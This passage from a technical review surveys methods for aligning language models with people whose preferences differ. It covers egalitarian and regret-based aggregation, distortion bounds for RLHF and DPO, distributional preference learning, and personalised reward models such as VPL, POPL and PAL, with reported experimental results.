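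*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead draws on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory and proposes maximising the utility of the worst-off group, with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. In the Pell Grant example, this rule can fail the low-income students it seems designed to protect. If leaving the grant out is worth 0 to both groups, including it gives high-income students −1, so they become the worst-off group and the rule leaves it out. If low-income students start from a worse position, with both of their utilities 12 lower, they get −2 with the grant information and −12 without it, so the rule includes it, even though every comparison stays the same.

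The objection is decisive if comparisons are the only evidence. A developer who knows from other evidence which group is worse off can set a common zero, which makes the worst-off group well defined. Reward models don't supply this knowledge. The small penalty on large scores makes each group's scores average zero across the answers, but that zero is only a convention. The egalitarian rule also ignores group size, so a very small group can decide the outcome.

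The argument for a weighted average assumes that a rule scores each answer using only people's utilities for that answer. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much utility a group loses compared with the policy that is best for it. Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities does not change its regret. Including the grant gives high-income students a regret of 1, while leaving it out gives low-income students a regret of 10, so this rule includes it wherever each group's zero is set. Its weakness is that a group's regret depends on the best alternative available, so adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others.

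Comparing people's regrets, like averaging their utilities, requires a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model sets this unit by how consistently a person chooses, so a decisive annotator counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. Proposition 3.1 also does not establish what the weights should be. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weights as the natural choice, but they call aggregation a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

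### How much welfare is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far comparisons can lead a developer from the goal of maximizing average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that a method produces. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and multiply each utility gap by a number k before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher k means more consistent annotators.

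With one comparison per annotator and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), even with unlimited data. For k = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population in which, for example, about 5% of annotators give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the other annotators give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.02. Every comparison splits evenly, so the data can't show which answer is special, even though that answer's average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others. The minority's strong preference counts for too little because σ flattens as the utility gap grows. If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility gaps, win rates would reveal average utilities.

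Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. When k is large, its distortion can reach about k, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. The distortion never exceeds the square of that minimum, which is 6.4 for k = 5. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis. Even the minimum grows without limit as annotators approach perfect consistency, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how much they care.

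Limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point can make RLHF and DPO much worse. In one construction, most people love answer c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. The starting model almost never gives c, so the limit effectively leaves a choice between a and b, and a is far better on average. But nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c, and because of the minority's votes, b beats c slightly more often than a does. RLHF therefore favours b, and its distortion grows exponentially with k. If the developer samples the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, distortion is unbounded even for fixed k.

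The exponential result requires the sampled answers to differ greatly from those the starting model usually gives. Developers often sample answers from the starting model itself, and for that case Gölz and colleagues could prove only the lower bound of about k. Their ratios also depend on where zero lies on the utility scale, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 1 to every utility would leave all choices unchanged but bring every ratio below 2.

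Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion exactly, whatever the limit and however the developer samples pairs. It uses win rates directly instead of fitting a score to each answer, and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the limit. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility. A policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against that one cannot have an average utility further below it than the minimum distortion allows.

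## From reward distributions to reward models for individual users

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) alongside their proofs. The method aims to use comparisons to show developers where people disagree. This is a more modest goal than estimating people's average utility, which comparisons may not reveal. Later researchers wanted to do more than detect disagreement, and built reward models that predict what a particular user would choose.

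### How DPL works

In the mean-and-variance version of DPL, the reward model outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which define a normal distribution of utilities. To predict a comparison, it treats each answer's utility as a random draw from that answer's distribution and assumes that the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so the predicted chance that a beats b is

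Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. A wide spread pulls predictions towards 50%. If the means differ by 1, the prediction is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

The categorical version has ten evenly spaced utility levels from 0 to 1, and the model outputs a probability for each. The predicted chance that a beats b is the total probability that a has the higher level, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can represent an answer that half of the annotators love and half hate. A normal distribution for that answer would be centred on a middling utility that nobody assigns to it.

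In both versions, the spread stands for differences between contexts and not for the model's own uncertainty, so more data need not shrink it. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise it for a whole dataset with a version of r², the familiar statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer).

If the answers' means have a variance of 3 and the variance within each answer's distribution averages 1, r² is 0.75, and hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation. For a single answer, high variance signals hidden context. In the toy example where answers from 0.8 upwards are worth either double or nothing, DPL correctly gave those answers a high variance.

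A developer can read through the answers with the widest spreads or change how the reward model scores answers. Risk-averse scoring replaces the mean with a low quantile. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01-quantile, the level that an answer's utility falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.33, so it ranks below a safer answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.53.

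### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on the HH-RLHF data, with the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements merged. They fine-tuned reward models from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to prompts people had written to get harmful answers out of chatbots. Each pair had one safe answer and one unsafe answer. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

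| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

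Learning a distribution did not help by itself. Both versions of DPL, when scored by their means, preferred the unsafe answer more often than the standard model did. Scoring by the low quantile reduced unsafe choices because it penalised answers that were helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other. With this scoring, categorical DPL made 25 unsafe choices and the mean-and-variance version made 38, compared with 47 for the standard model.

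The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture, so it did detect the conflict. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, r² is informative only for comparing datasets within the same version. Careless labelling would also lower r², because DPL does not distinguish inattention from differences in values.

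The researchers had to alter the data to hide the criterion. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a conflict that can't be inferred from the prompts, but gives little evidence of how much hidden conflict the original data contained.

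The researchers also did not train a chatbot on the risk-averse scores. Training searches for answers that score well, so it would favour any harmful answer whose spread the reward model had underestimated. A test on 187 fixed pairs cannot show how often that would happen.

### What the learned distribution can miss

The DPL loss draws the two utilities in a comparison independently, even though the same annotator judges both answers. Suppose half of the annotators give answers a and b utilities of 1 and 0.9, and the other half give them 0 and −0.1. Everyone prefers a. But a model with the correct distribution for each answer would predict that a wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the time it would draw 0 for a and 0.9 for b, a combination that no annotator holds. The formula implies that training would push such a model away from the correct distributions.

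If we add an answer c that is worth 0.5 to everyone, it wins half of its comparisons with a and half of those with b. The mean-and-variance version can fit all these results almost perfectly by giving a and b tiny spreads and c an enormous one. Risk-averse scoring would then rank c last, although c has the highest true 0.01-quantile (0.5, compared with 0 for a and −0.1 for b). Larger datasets constrain the fit more, since each answer's spread has to fit all its comparisons.

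Part of this problem lies in the data, because comparisons do not set a common zero for the two groups' utilities. If the second group's utilities were all 1 higher, its choices would be the same, but c would be the contested answer instead of a and b. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open the question of when DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise a related objection about tasks with several steps. Suppose states A and C are each worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, while state B is worth the reverse. A robot that visits A and B gives each group 1, while one that visits A and C gives the first group 2 and the second nothing. If the groups are equally large, DPL assigns the same distribution to all three states, so it cannot distinguish the fair route from the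 unfair one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues see no such problem in fine-tuning language models, because the risk of a single output depends only on that output's distribution. This is correct once the distribution is known, but the 75% example concerns how DPL learns the distribution.

In the Pell Grant example, risk aversion also protects high-income students, who don't need the protection, by leaving the grant out. The 0.01-quantile for mentioning the grant is −1, its value to those students, compared with 0 for leaving it out. Ranking answers by their means in the mean-and-variance version would not help either. A normal distribution's mean is also its median, so if the model predicts that most students prefer the answer without the grant, it must give that answer the higher mean.

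Learning a distribution of utilities also differs from distributional pluralism, which concerns how often a chatbot gives each answer. DPL estimates how much the value of one answer varies between people, and a chatbot trained to maximise DPL's mean or a low quantile would still favour the top-scoring answer.

It is unclear whether any developer uses DPL in a released chatbot. The papers that propose DPL or compare their own methods with it mention no such use, but companies publish little about their reward models.

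### Inferring a user's preferences with VPL

DPL can show that an answer divides people, but not which side a particular user is on. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) call DPL the "closest work to ours" in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), aims to predict an individual user's preferences by inferring the hidden context from that user's earlier choices.

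VPL's encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that summarises the person's preferences. Its reward model takes an answer and a vector drawn from that distribution, and outputs a score r(a, z). For a given z, the chance of choosing one answer over another follows the Bradley-Terry model. The method needs no demographic information, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

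Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed choices averaged over every possible z, but that average is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

average of log p(choice | z) − KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is an average over vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution q, and it rewards vectors that help to predict the user's choices. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from a fixed prior distribution p(z). It discourages the encoder from storing information in the vector that does little to improve the predictions. For language models, Poddar and colleagues first turn each prompt and answer into an embedding. The encoder combines the embeddings of a user's past comparisons through an attention layer, and a small network scores new answers.

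The learned rewards can also be far larger for one user than for another, which makes it difficult to train one system to serve both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace r(a, z) with the average probability that the user would prefer a to the other options in the data. This Borda count for a single user puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but makes them depend on which other options the data contain. In simulated robot tasks, the change made the trained policies more successful.

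The main comparison between VPL and DPL used UF-P-2, a dataset with two simulated users. One always prefers the answer with the higher helpfulness score, and the other always prefers the answer with the higher honesty score. With Llama-2-7B, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 49.5% for DPL and 47.2% for a standard reward model.

That gap reflects the design of the test more than the quality of DPL. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so if the two users appear equally often, a model that does not know who is choosing can be right only half the time, however well it has learned the distribution of utilities. Only VPL received the user's earlier choices. The comparison shows that those choices are useful and that VPL can use them, but it does not show that DPL estimates disagreement badly. The Llama-2-7B figures also come from a single training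 run.

In another of their datasets, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four kinds of pet and disagree about the middle two. With GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, DPL's score fell from 95.0% on the full dataset to 70.6% on the disagreements alone, while VPL scored 100% on both. VPL's advantage was smaller on a dataset with four simulated users, where it scored 61.5% and DPL scored 52.9%.

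VPL tolerated some inconsistency in users' choices. It still beat the earlier methods when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the choices given to its encoder. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, it performed about as well as a standard reward model. They drew the choices from a small fixed set of questions, 16 in the Llama-2-7B experiment. They list this and their use of simulated users as limitations, and hope to learn instead from preferences that people reveal in conversation. They also showed in simulated robot tasks that choosing the most informative questions could halve the number a user had to answer.

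### Several reward functions instead of one distribution

Unlike VPL, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, does not require information about which comparisons belong together. It searches for a set of complete reward functions that is meant to include one for each group of annotators.

POPL's search starts with random candidates. It puts the comparisons in random order and goes through them one by one, keeping only the candidates that rank the chosen answer higher. If none of the remaining candidates does, it keeps them all. When one candidate is left, it joins the next generation, and the process repeats with a new random order. POPL then perturbs the survivors and starts again. Because each order gives priority to different comparisons, candidates that suit a minority can survive. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's optimal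 policy is Pareto-optimal on the combined comparisons, meaning here that no rival satisfies all the comparisons it does. Their proof assumes that annotators never make mistakes.

On the same test of safe and unsafe answers, POPL scored the unsafe answer higher in 17.6% of pairs when using the average score of its reward functions, and in 15.0% when using their 10th percentile. Risk-averse categorical DPL still did slightly better at 13.4%, a difference of about three pairs. POPL has the practical advantage of adjusting only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took under an hour on one GPU.

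*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does use annotators' identities, and describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of answers, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. Answers closer to the user's ideal point score higher. The system learns the space and the prototypes from all users' data. For a new user, it learns only the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

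This means PAL needs little data from each new user. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough users in the training data, the number of comparisons needed per user grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the much larger dimension of the embeddings. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after ten comparisons each, while a personalised form of DPO predicted about 55%. The preferences in that test simply followed length, with a majority of users preferring longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. Chen and colleagues note that PAL cannot represent someone whose tastes are not a mixture of the prototypes.

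### Putting the context into words

A latent vector or a set of weights has no obvious meaning to the user it describes. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues propose stating the context in plain language, for example, that the reader is five years old or wants a scientific explanation. They object that a distributional reward model leaves hidden context implicit, so it does not settle which of two conflicting preferences applies.

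Their approach first chooses a context and then judges the answers in that context. They prove that the error in a model's predicted utility gap between two answers is at most the error it would make with the right context plus the change in its prediction from using the wrong one. If a model judges well in any stated context, the remaining task is to find the right context.

To test the first condition, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends entirely on the stated context. Without the context, every model scored about 50%. With a one-sentence criterion, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 86.7%, and a version fine-tuned on such examples reached 98.5%. Models still sometimes failed to apply the context. When the instructions asked for bad answers and told the ordinary reward model to rate poor ones highly, it still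 scored the usual winner higher in 65% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo infer a written user profile from past choices, which brings their approach close to VPL. A user could read and correct such a profile. The fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo simulated the five users in this test from written profiles, so a few sentences were bound to describe them well.

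Some projects record the relevant context from the start. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites the Borda result as a reason not to fit a single reward to judgements from many cultures about who should receive humanitarian aid first. Its model combines eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria, based on what is known about the participant. Nowak has so far trained it only on a synthetic population.

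### Evidence from real people

Simulated users have clear, stable preferences, and researchers decide how much the users disagree. Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between AI-generated images. PAL predicted 70.0% of choices on test images that were not in the training data, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a much larger model trained on the same dataset. However, PAL could beat the earlier models even with a single prototype, so the improvement did not depend on personalisation. When the researchers added coloured filters to the images and simulated groups that preferred red or blue, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

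Chen and colleagues suspect that existing datasets hide people's differences. Annotators get strict instructions on what to value, and a small fraction of users supplies much of the data. Personalisation can do little if the way a dataset was collected removed most of the disagreement.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant of DPO on PRISM, a dataset from more than 1,500 people that deliberately includes controversial topics. DPO uses one fixed β to represent preference strength. MixDPO instead averages the predicted probability of a choice over a learned distribution of β, which allows some choices to be more decisive than others. With the language model Pythia-2.8B, MixDPO separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly than DPO when each demographic subgroup had equal weight in the average, and about as well as DPO when the average was over all comparisons.

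MixDPO's distribution, unlike DPL's, is over preference strength (β), which is always positive. The model therefore predicts that everyone leans towards the same answer and that people differ only in how consistently they choose it. It can represent both hesitant and decisive annotators, but not two groups with opposite preferences. It also does not learn which person has which strength, so it makes no predictions for individual users.

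### From individual models back to a shared decision

A chatbot can sometimes serve each user separately, but a rule for moderating an online forum has to apply to everyone. For such shared decisions, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because it is independent of clones. The system implements the call for explicit aggregation in the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which Freedman co-authored.

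The jurors share a small set of basic reward functions and differ only in their weights on them. In earlier work that Freedman cites, Shenfeld and colleagues found that ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. When a society's values change, the developer can recruit new annotators and fit their weights without retraining the basic functions. Freedman allows negative weights, unlike PAL, so one juror can oppose what another favors. In the simulations, the typical sixteenth-century traditionalist has a weight of −1.0 on equality, and the typical twenty-first-century progressive has a weight of 1.2. Because the basic functions stay fixed, a moral concern absent from the original data would be hard to add later. Both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome in these simulations.

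In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) look instead for what users have in common. They adopt the hidden context framework but assume that everyone strongly prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour. A single reward model then learns this shared preference, because an option that everyone prefers always has the higher Borda count. But the model also learns the goals of whichever group supplies most of the data. Lin and Brown prove that when that group's share is above a certain threshold, the model ranks all options exactly as the group does.

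Their alternative uses an encoder like VPL's to learn a range of behaviours, each of which suits some users and should therefore be safe. For a new task, a second policy learns to combine these behaviours using only a reward for completing the task. In simulated control tasks, this greatly reduced safety violations compared with training on the task reward alone. It also worked better than a single reward model when one annotator supplied most of the data. The method relies on users agreeing about what counts as unsafe, and where they disagree, the learned behaviours would reflect that.
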